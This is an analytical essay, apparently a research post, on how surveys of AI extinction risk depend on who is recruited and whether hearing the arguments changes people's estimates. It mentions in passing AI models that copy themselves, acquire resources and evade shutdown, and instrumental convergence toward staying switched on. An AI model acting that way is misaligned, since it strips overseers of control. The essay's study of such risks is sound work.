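The XPT's experts and superforecasters never answered the questions in the second format, so nobody knows how much of the experts' 3% depends on the percentage scale. An employee of the Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller for both groups. Most of the experts had already formed views about the risks, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The agreement on natural causes supports this, since people who answer 0.004% when the evidence justifies it do not limit themselves to whole percentages.

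But a much smaller effect could still matter a lot. The public's estimates fell by a factor of more than half a million. If the AI experts' median fell by a factor of only ten, it would be 0.3%, below the superforecasters' published figure. Knowing a lot about AI doesn't obviously protect anyone from this effect. Karger recalled a journalist asking Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and put it at about 15%.

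The experts had also seen a different kind of comparison figure in the tournament's background material on AI, which listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them 5%. An expert unsure whether to write 0.5% or 5% could easily have been swayed toward 5%. The superforecasters had the same material and still began at 0.5%, so the list didn't determine anyone's answer, but it may have had more influence on people who already trusted its authors.

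The Institute could find out by randomly assigning new experts and superforecasters to the two formats. If both groups' estimates fell by the same factor, the experts' estimates would still be eight times the superforecasters', and the questions about self-selection and specialist knowledge would remain open. But an official deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction needs to know the level of risk as well as the ratio between the groups' estimates, and would have reason to distrust both groups' numbers.

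## How estimates vary with the way respondents are recruited

The XPT asked everyone the same questions, but its experts were suitable people who had volunteered. Other surveys have found respondents through a guest list, the author lists of AI conferences, or a search for prominent specialists. The median probabilities these surveys report for extinction or something close to it range from a few per cent to 25%. The surveys also differ in their questions and dates, so recruitment may explain only part of that range.

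### An invitation-only summit

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leading figures in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nine of them gave 70% or more, and nobody gave less than 5%.

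The question covered both human extinction and humanity losing control of its future, whether from AI or any other cause. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. The 25% is therefore not comparable with the 6% that the XPT's experts gave for extinction from any cause.

The organisers warned that the respondents were a self-selected group of people working on existential risk, probably skewed towards those who already thought the danger deserved attention. Some readers thought the problem was more serious. One objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing the outlook of a particular network, encouraged them to read memos by its central figures, and then presented the poll as the opinion of the field's leaders. They guessed that the network represented about 30% of thinking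 on existential risk and AI safety. The organisers agreed that an event about existential risk would select for such views, but replied that attendees' votes had largely decided which memos got attention and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading any.

Another commenter listed groups with different outlooks, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine learning researchers. Inviting more of all three would not necessarily have lowered the median, because MIRI and the pause campaigners are probably more worried than the average attendee. So the survey may be roughly right about what people in the field believe, even though it is a poor guide to what an informed but unselected group would say.

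A third commenter pointed out that the field also selects for people who expect powerful AI soon, since anyone who thinks it is a century away has less reason to work on its dangers. Survey respondents who expected artificial general intelligence sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. At that correlation, someone who expected it one standard deviation earlier than average would, on average, give a risk estimate about 6 percentage points higher. The true effect could be larger, because nearly everyone at the summit expected the technology within 20 years.

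The XPT's groups can be compared on the same question and date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* quotes their median estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 as 4.75% among 15 general existential-risk specialists, 3% among AI experts, and 2% among nuclear and biological experts. People who had chosen existential risk as their subject gave the highest estimates, but the groups were so small that their confidence intervals overlap widely.

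### Asking everyone who published

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts, invites people based on their publications, whether or not they are interested in existential risk. For the 2023 edition, the researchers looked for everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They emailed about 18,500 working addresses, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and offered $50 for a survey that took roughly 16 minutes. They received 2,778 responses (15%).

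Everyone received a question about how good or bad AI's long-run effects would be, and one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" effects, such as extinction, assuming machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
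| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second question, but within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The answers are somewhat inconsistent. The median probability of extinction through loss of control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen and so cannot be more likely. The question format also seems to matter. For the question about extremely bad effects, respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and the mean for extremely bad was 9%. The second question asked for a single probability, and the mean was 16.2%.

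Changes in wording moved the median or the mean by up to about a factor of two. The summit's median was five times the usual ESPAI median, and even the lowest answer at the summit equalled that ESPAI median. The summit question's wider scope and the two years between the surveys may explain some of this difference, but it would be surprising if they explained all of it, given how differently the organisers recruited the two groups.

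Estimates don't always rise over time. Between the survey's 2022 and 2023 editions, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A separate 2019 survey of authors from two of the same conferences found a median of 2%, so medians from even similar samples can differ by more than a factor of two.

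AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but had not released the results by October 2025, when it published its *FAQ* about the survey's methods. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 edition as the latest large expert survey. The best-known median estimate from AI researchers is therefore three years old and predates most of the progress that might have changed their minds.

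### The 85% who did not reply

A vague invitation limits self-selection but doesn't remove it. People could recognise the organisers, remember an earlier edition of the survey or look at the first few questions before deciding. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the median risk estimate would be too high.

AI Impacts found little sign that self-selection skewed its survey's estimates. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so safety researchers can't have made up much of the sample. Respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole group. Few people could have quit in protest at the extinction questions, since 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey.

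Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates, which suggests that interest alone doesn't explain the summit's 25%. Plenty of AI researchers think about the effects of advanced AI without becoming nearly that worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, so what researchers read may matter more than how long they think.

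The researchers also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who had not responded. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The lower response rate in Asia may have lowered the overall estimate, because respondents who had studied there as undergraduates gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

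Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes interviews with two people who declined to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and thought many of them assumed the existential-risk point of view. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said she generally ignores strangers' emails asking for more work. She suspected that junior researchers and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply. The citation figures support her suspicion about junior researchers, but junior and senior respondents gave similar probabilities for an extremely bad outcome.

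Dietterich's case is more troubling because his opinions led him to decline. From a tiny informal poll, AI Impacts suggests that around 10% of non-respondents might have done the same. Among respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. By a rough calculation, if a tenth of the non-respondents would have answered zero and the rest resembled the respondents, 53% of all invitees would have given at least 5%, and the median would have stayed at 5% or above. The median would fall below 5% if about one in six non-respondents would have answered zero. When AI Impacts asked people in 2024 why they were declining, only 12 replied, and two of them mentioned objections to the likely effects of such research. That is also one in six, but 12 replies are too few for a reliable estimate.

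Mitchell also complained that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who study discrimination or surveillance by existing AI systems are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security either. They know a lot about AI and often think talk of extinction distracts from more urgent harms. Their absence from both samples probably raises the estimates, though nobody has measured by how much.

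Critics also point to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism. The survey's leader, Katja Grace, replied that she had written one of the best pieces against the argument that AI will cause extinction. In 2022 she tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including MIRI's, and saw no systematic difference in response rates. This is some evidence that the organisers' reputation doesn't determine who replies, though it wasn't a careful experiment.

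### The possibility that AI researchers are too optimistic

AI researchers are self-selected too, possibly in the opposite direction. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases has more reason to help build it than someone who thinks it will probably kill everyone. If this affects who becomes a researcher, the 5% median could be lower than what randomly chosen people would say after learning as much about AI.

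Researchers are fairly hopeful. In ESPAI 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has repeatedly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025, provides similar evidence. In its eighth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

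But 69.8% of superforecasters, who had not chosen careers in AI, expected a positive effect. Experts may be more hopeful than the public for the same reasons superforecasters are, perhaps greater knowledge or a more comfortable life. Also, of the ESPAI respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one, so recruiting optimists would lower estimates of extinction risk by less than one might expect.

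Working in AI could also change what people believe after they join. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, writes that he long played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning and says the release of ChatGPT made it impossible to sustain. He didn't join the field out of fear and had a strong incentive to dismiss its dangers, so his change of mind deserves some weight, but he is only one person.

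### A panel chosen for professional standing

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for strong professional credentials when recruiting experts for LEAP. The experts include professors of computer science and economics, staff at AI companies, and people working on AI policy, some of them at organisations concerned with AI safety. The initial panel had over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been unusually engaged participants in earlier studies, and the Institute weighted the group's answers to match the US population.

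In the first three waves, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists made similar forecasts about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. If the AI industry mainly attracted people with inflated hopes for the technology, its staff should have expected faster progress than the economists did. The groups might still disagree about extinction, which these questions didn't cover.

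The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, did ask about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

The superforecasters gave a higher figure than the experts on this LEAP question, which reverses their order in the XPT. Superforecasters evidently don't dismiss every warning about AI. Respondents most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, and one can imagine either killing 50 people without any theory about superintelligent machines. The superforecasters' scepticism in the XPT was about much larger disasters. If the experts in LEAP simply exaggerated danger habitually, they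 should have given the higher figure here too.

The ninth wave also asked about a catastrophe caused by AI. The published summary gives medians only for the experts, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters or the public would again be less worried about an event on this scale. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the experts' median chance of catastrophe is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the medians are 1%, 5% and 10%.

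The AI experts in the XPT put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, without assuming rapid progress. LEAP's experts gave a lower figure even when told to assume rapid progress, and despite four more years of striking advances in AI. The two surveys came from the same institute and used almost the same definition of catastrophe, so recruitment is a likely reason for the difference. LEAP recruited more by academic and professional rank than the XPT did, and less from the existential risk community.

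### A share mistaken for a probability

Turning LEAP's conditional estimates into a single figure requires the probability of rapid progress. An early LEAP report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a rapid scenario by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post by titotal, shows that the experts had instead predicted what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose "rapid progress" in 2030 as the best description of the previous years. The post builds on an observation by another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard.

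A predicted share of votes can be very different from a probability. Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% will choose it even if it isn't. If she considers rapid progress 23% likely, the share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

But if she expects a share of 23%, she must consider rapid progress only about 4% likely. Readers therefore need to know her opinion of the panel to work out her opinion of AI.

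The mistake could affect an estimate of risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 10% if progress is rapid and 2% otherwise. Treating the 23% as the probability of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 3.8%, while using the 4% in the example gives 2.3%. The question ran to three and a half pages and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it, so the experts may not have made the calculation at all, and nobody can now tell which question each person answered.

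The Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger defended asking about the panel because the answers can be scored in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. He also said the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest. titotal suggested asking for the probability directly, then adding questions about the panel that can be scored. The eighth wave came closer to this by asking for the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. The answer is a probability, but it still depends on the panel's judgment.

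### People who leave and people who stay

Selection continues after people join a field. In October 2026, Bengio called on employees who prioritise safety to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. If many did, the remaining staff would seem less worried on average, even if nobody had changed their mind.

Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers put the risk of extinction at 20% and the other 70 put it at 2%, for an average of 7.4%. Twenty of those who said 20% leave for a safety organisation whose 20 existing staff average 15%. The company's average falls to 4.25% and the safety organisation's rises to 17.5%, so the gap grows from 7.6 percentage points to 13.25. A pollster who surveyed both places before and after the move might conclude that researchers had become more polarised, though no one had changed their estimate.

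In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton explains his decision to leave Anthropic, a leading AI company, for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He thinks humanity may not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any person. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at Anthropic, resigned the same month and left the industry altogether. If Coxon stops publishing on AI, a future survey of recent authors will miss him.

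Other employees who are just as alarmed have stayed. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes workers at several companies organising to raise awareness of the risks, and some urging executives to pause development. It drew on interviews with a dozen employees, which show that some worried people remain but not how common they are.

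Whether someone leaves an AI company depends on how much danger they see and what they think they can achieve by staying. In Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026), Coxon says many people at OpenAI, where he used to work, haven't deeply absorbed what is at stake. By his account, people at Anthropic understand it well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. Fear of AI may therefore be a reason to join one company and avoid another, and risk estimates from a sample of "AI company staff" could be higher or lower depending on which companies it covers.

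A survey that follows the same people can distinguish changes in their views from changes in their jobs. LEAP compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took both its first and eighth waves. They predicted how important a technology AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' predictions rose by an average of 0.2 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. New recruits can't explain those increases, because the comparison leaves them out. The same method would show whether people's estimates of extinction risk change after they leave an AI company, provided they keep answering the survey.

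### The samples side by side

The last column of the table shows whether each median is probably higher or lower than what an informed, unselected group would say. The medians come from answers to different questions.

| Sample | Recruitment | Question | Median | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard audience | Chose to attend a talk on AI risk | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 40–60% | Upward |
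| Summit attendees, 2026 | Invited as leaders in existential risk | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% | Upward |
| ESPAI authors, 2023 | All reachable authors at six venues; 15% replied | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 5% | Unclear: sceptics may have declined, but optimists may be likelier to enter AI |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Volunteers, some from existential risk organisations | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Probably upward |
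| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Volunteers with a record of accuracy | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Unclear: some doubters refused, but habits from short-run questions may lower estimates |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Sought for professional standing | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Unclear: includes both AI developers and safety specialists |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | Record of accuracy | AI event killing 50 or costing $100 billion by 2050 | 70% | Unclear |
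| LEAP public, 2026 | Mostly engaged participants in earlier studies, weighted to match the US | Same as LEAP superforecasters | 35% | Unclear: less selected, but also less informed |

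## Whether hearing the arguments closes the gap

Comparing samples can show that estimates depend on who is recruited, but not whether people with low estimates would raise them if they knew more. Informing them would test this. Outsiders' estimates should move towards the specialists' if they differ only because outsiders know less, but the gap should persist if it comes from the outlook people bring to the subject.

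Information that is new to both sides won't close the gap between them. Suppose one person puts a risk at 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, and another puts it at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. If both learn something that triples the odds, they end at 0.3% and 50%. The gap closes only if one of them learns something the other had already taken into account. To explain the whole gap, the knowledge the first person lacks would have to multiply their odds by 333.

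### Eight weeks on AI alone

Some readers blamed the XPT's format for the lack of movement that Karger and colleagues reported. They suspected that the superforecasters hadn't absorbed the arguments about AI or that nobody had explained them well. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up that let participants examine the arguments more thoroughly. In April and May 2023, 22 people spent eight weeks on AI in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

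Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The organisers expected the other eleven, the "concerned" group, to put the chance above 10%. To recruit this group, they began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

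Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The organisers gave the sceptics a reading list on AI risk and held three question sessions for them with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The project was therefore a better test of whether ignorance explains the sceptics' low estimates than of whether specialists would lower their own after long exposure to good criticism.

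| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |

The median sceptic's odds rose by a factor of 1.2, but would have had to rise by a factor of 333 to close the gap. The sceptics' mean estimate fell. Excluding one who corrected a typing error, five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

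In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because policymakers or the public were taking AI more seriously, which they could have noticed without the project. Only one gave a reason closer to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

The organisers' choice of participants limits what the result can show. The sceptics had already heard arguments for AI risk during the XPT, and any superforecaster persuaded to go above 1% would have been ineligible. The project therefore tested people who had already resisted persuasion and who may be harder to convince than a typical outsider. Their low estimates also weren't new evidence about the risk, and a writer at Astral Codex Ten who had lowered his own estimate after the XPT declined to lower it again.

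Small shifts are also common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) asked participants whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues first considered whether the two sides had failed to engage with each other. At the end, they asked everyone to summarise the best arguments on both sides, and participants mostly described the other side's arguments as that side would have. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted theories without real-life examples. Sceptics knew that the concerned group thought AI would be hard to align and that competition would make developers careless. This is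 moderate evidence that the disagreement was not a simple misunderstanding, though some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

Another possibility was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. The organisers and participants proposed about 250 cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory.

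The calculation for one typical pair, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, shows how much this could help. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If an evaluator found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would be 30.3 points. Otherwise Yael would drop to 19.4%, and the gap would be 19.2. Combining their forecasts gives the finding a 22% chance, so the gap they should expect is

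0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

The gap is about one point smaller than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and find that it falls by about 5%, or 1.2 points. Most of the reduction comes from Yael becoming less worried if the abilities don't appear.

The effect was bound to be small for the sceptics. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because their possible later estimates have to average 0.1%. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate to 1% if an evaluator had found the dangerous abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

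Some evidence might not help close the gap because people interpret it differently. Ten of the 22 participants would be more worried about AI if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year before 2070. Eight would be less worried, some of them because such growth would suggest that people had learned to control powerful AI. Both camps were divided on how such growth would affect their worry.

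Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each side was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If the median superforecaster from the XPT came to put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more, the median sceptic's estimate would move to 1%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's would drop to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered this change in the researchers' views said it wouldn't affect their own estimates.

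So both sides were already deferring in part, but to different people. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that participants would assume their trusted peers had learned something important, rather than that they wanted to conform. Either way, the gap depends partly on whom each side trusts, so hearing the arguments won't close it.

The organisers also asked the groups for the longer-term probability of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human wellbeing. The groups' forecasts were much closer on this question.

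| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The medians in a column needn't add up to 100%. In the last row, the concerned group's median chance of a bad outcome within 1,000 years was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected long delays while people built capable robots, put AI to use throughout the economy and dealt with the last tasks that still needed humans.

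The totals of 40% and 30% are close, but they combine different fears, so the two groups agree less than they seem to. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics were more worried than the concerned group about people misusing AI in ways that would make life much worse. Still, the sceptics' long-run figures show that they didn't dismiss all talk of disaster, and one of them called even a 1% risk high.

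The last explanation was a difference in worldview. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in practice.

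This fits the idea that prior outlook drives the gap, but people can also learn an outlook. Superforecasters may assume slow change because that assumption has served them well on hundreds of questions. The Institute noticed that the sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, and wondered whether personality affects estimates of AI risk. It didn't measure personality, so it couldn't test this.

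### An evening at Harvard

The Harvard audience had made no such commitment to either side, though they had chosen to come. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a March 2026 event at which Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after.

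Respondents chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
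|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The people with most to learn moved furthest, but this doesn't clearly support the idea that outsiders simply lack information. Before the event, people who knew little were about as worried as people who knew a lot, so there was no gap to close. The talk left them more worried than the better-informed members of the audience. Newcomers may be easier to move because they haven't yet heard the replies to the arguments. The experts' average fell because of only two people, so it is weak evidence about the effect of expertise.

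Newcomers who weren't worried about AI risk had little reason to spend an evening on it, so the least worried probably didn't attend. The similar starting estimates therefore don't show that reading about AI risk has no effect in general.

The study had no comparison group and no follow-up to see whether the change lasted. People may also have felt they ought to sound more worried after an hour on the subject, even though the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares wrote the paper, and one of them was the speaker whose persuasiveness it measured.

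### What counterarguments did

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a more varied test, though its organisers call it small and scrappy. They asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed each person one of eleven short arguments, and asked again. About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main round.

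In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged. In the main round, the organisers left out the counterarguments, and 20% of people raised their estimates while 15% lowered them. The average rose by about 1.3%. The organisers think the counterarguments explain the reversal, and estimates also rose overall in a later round without them. But they didn't randomly assign people to see counterarguments, and the first round was very small.

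Even the small rise may have had little to do with the arguments. One of the eleven was a decoy, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It was among the worst at raising estimates, but respondents rated it the third most compelling. One person called an argument fairly compelling and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. People also gave lower starting estimates when they chose from buttons, which included "under 1%", than when they used a slider or typed a number.

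The argument from expert opinion, which said that experts give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, did worst at raising estimates. One reader suggested that people had moved towards the experts' figure, which for many would mean lowering their estimate, since the median starting estimate was 11%. If so, telling these people what experts think would narrow the gap by making them less worried.

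### Familiarity and concern among AI researchers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a link between familiarity and concern among AI experts. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than people, thought we could always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

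Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but people who are already worried may read more of it. Suppose 40 of 100 researchers have read the literature and 20 of them are worried, compared with 12 of the 60 who haven't. Reading might have raised the share who are worried from 20% to 50%. Or reading might have changed no one's mind, and 32 people were worried from the start, 20 of whom sought out the literature, compared with 20 of the other 68. A survey would give the same figures in both cases, but if everyone then read the literature, 50 people would end up worried in the first case and 32 in the second.

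The way Field recruited respondents makes the second explanation more plausible. About 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field found through an AI safety fellowship programme. By a rough calculation, if these ten or so people scored three points higher than the others on the five-point familiarity scale, they alone could produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

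The survey also contained a small experiment that does separate learning from selection. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three warned of dangers from advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the readings had any effect. Five minutes of reading is far less than years of study, so this result does little to rule out that learning matters.

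### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would combine Field's random assignment with at least the 80 hours the sceptics spent. Organisers would recruit several hundred adults at random, without telling them the subject, and pay them well enough that few refused or dropped out. A random half would study AI risk for several months, while the others spent as long on an unrelated subject. Both groups would give estimates on the same dates, so that news about AI affected them alike. The experiment would differ from a deliberative poll in its comparison group and length of study.

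Advocates and sceptics would write the material together. A reader of AI Impacts' post proposed following each counterargument with a reply, and the organisers could randomise which side came last for each participant. They would also record participants' outlook at the start, such as how fragile they think civilisation is, and later test whether participants could state each side's case to its supporters' satisfaction. If estimates typically vary by a factor of ten, 200 people in each group would give the experiment about an 85% chance of detecting a doubling in the estimates. Paying participants $30 an hour would cost about $1 million.

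| Result among those who studied AI risk | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Estimates approach the specialists' whichever side has the last word | Outsiders differed mainly because they knew less |
| Estimates settle far below the specialists' | The specialists' average depends heavily on who enters the field |
| Estimates follow whichever side has the last word | Participants can't judge the arguments well enough for their average to be a guide |
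| People split according to their outlook at the start | Outlook determines how people read the evidence, so a field's average depends on which outlook it attracts |

The public sometimes starts out more worried than the specialists, so participants' estimates could fall toward the specialists' as well as rise toward them. If they ended up far below, defenders of the specialists could reply that most participants hadn't followed the arguments. The organisers could test this by checking whether the participants who understood the material best were also the most worried.

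Researchers could measure self-selection more directly by offering paid work on AI risk to everyone who had finished studying it. Suppose the whole group's forecasts averaged 2%, and the forecasts of those who accepted the offer averaged 6%. Everyone would have had the same information and hours of study, so the four-point difference would come from who chose to accept.

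## Whose forecasts have been more accurate

Until someone runs such a study, a reader could weight each estimate in proportion to the forecaster's measured accuracy and ignore how the forecaster came to the subject. Credentials and interest in the subject wouldn't count, so a retired engineer who consistently beat specialists on scored questions would get more weight than the specialists.

### The case for proven forecasters

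The idea caught on partly because experts' records looked poor. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock scored the predictions of political experts. Specialists in a region were not much better than random guessing at predicting its future, according to *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an article for the Washington think tank IFP by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb.

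Tetlock also wrote that the specialists did no better than "dilettantes", which many readers took to mean talented amateurs. Leech checked the book and reports, in a comment on the evidence review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022), that the dilettantes in the book's main experiment were people with doctorates forecasting outside their own area, and that undergraduates did far worse. So the book is evidence that specialising adds little to the accuracy of people who are already highly educated, but not that laypeople can match them.

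The evidence for talented amateurs comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team with which Tetlock and Mellers won the IARPA contest. Its superforecasters were the top 2%, picked after the event, so they could simply have been lucky. If 5,000 people guessed at random, the top 100 would fall back to average the following year. Mellers and colleagues, in an article quoted in the discussion of Leech and Yagudin's review, report that the superforecasters became more accurate instead, which suggests some real skill. Some of the improvement may have come from working together, since the organisers put them in elite teams. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a Brier score of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts, against 0.195 for regular forecasters'.

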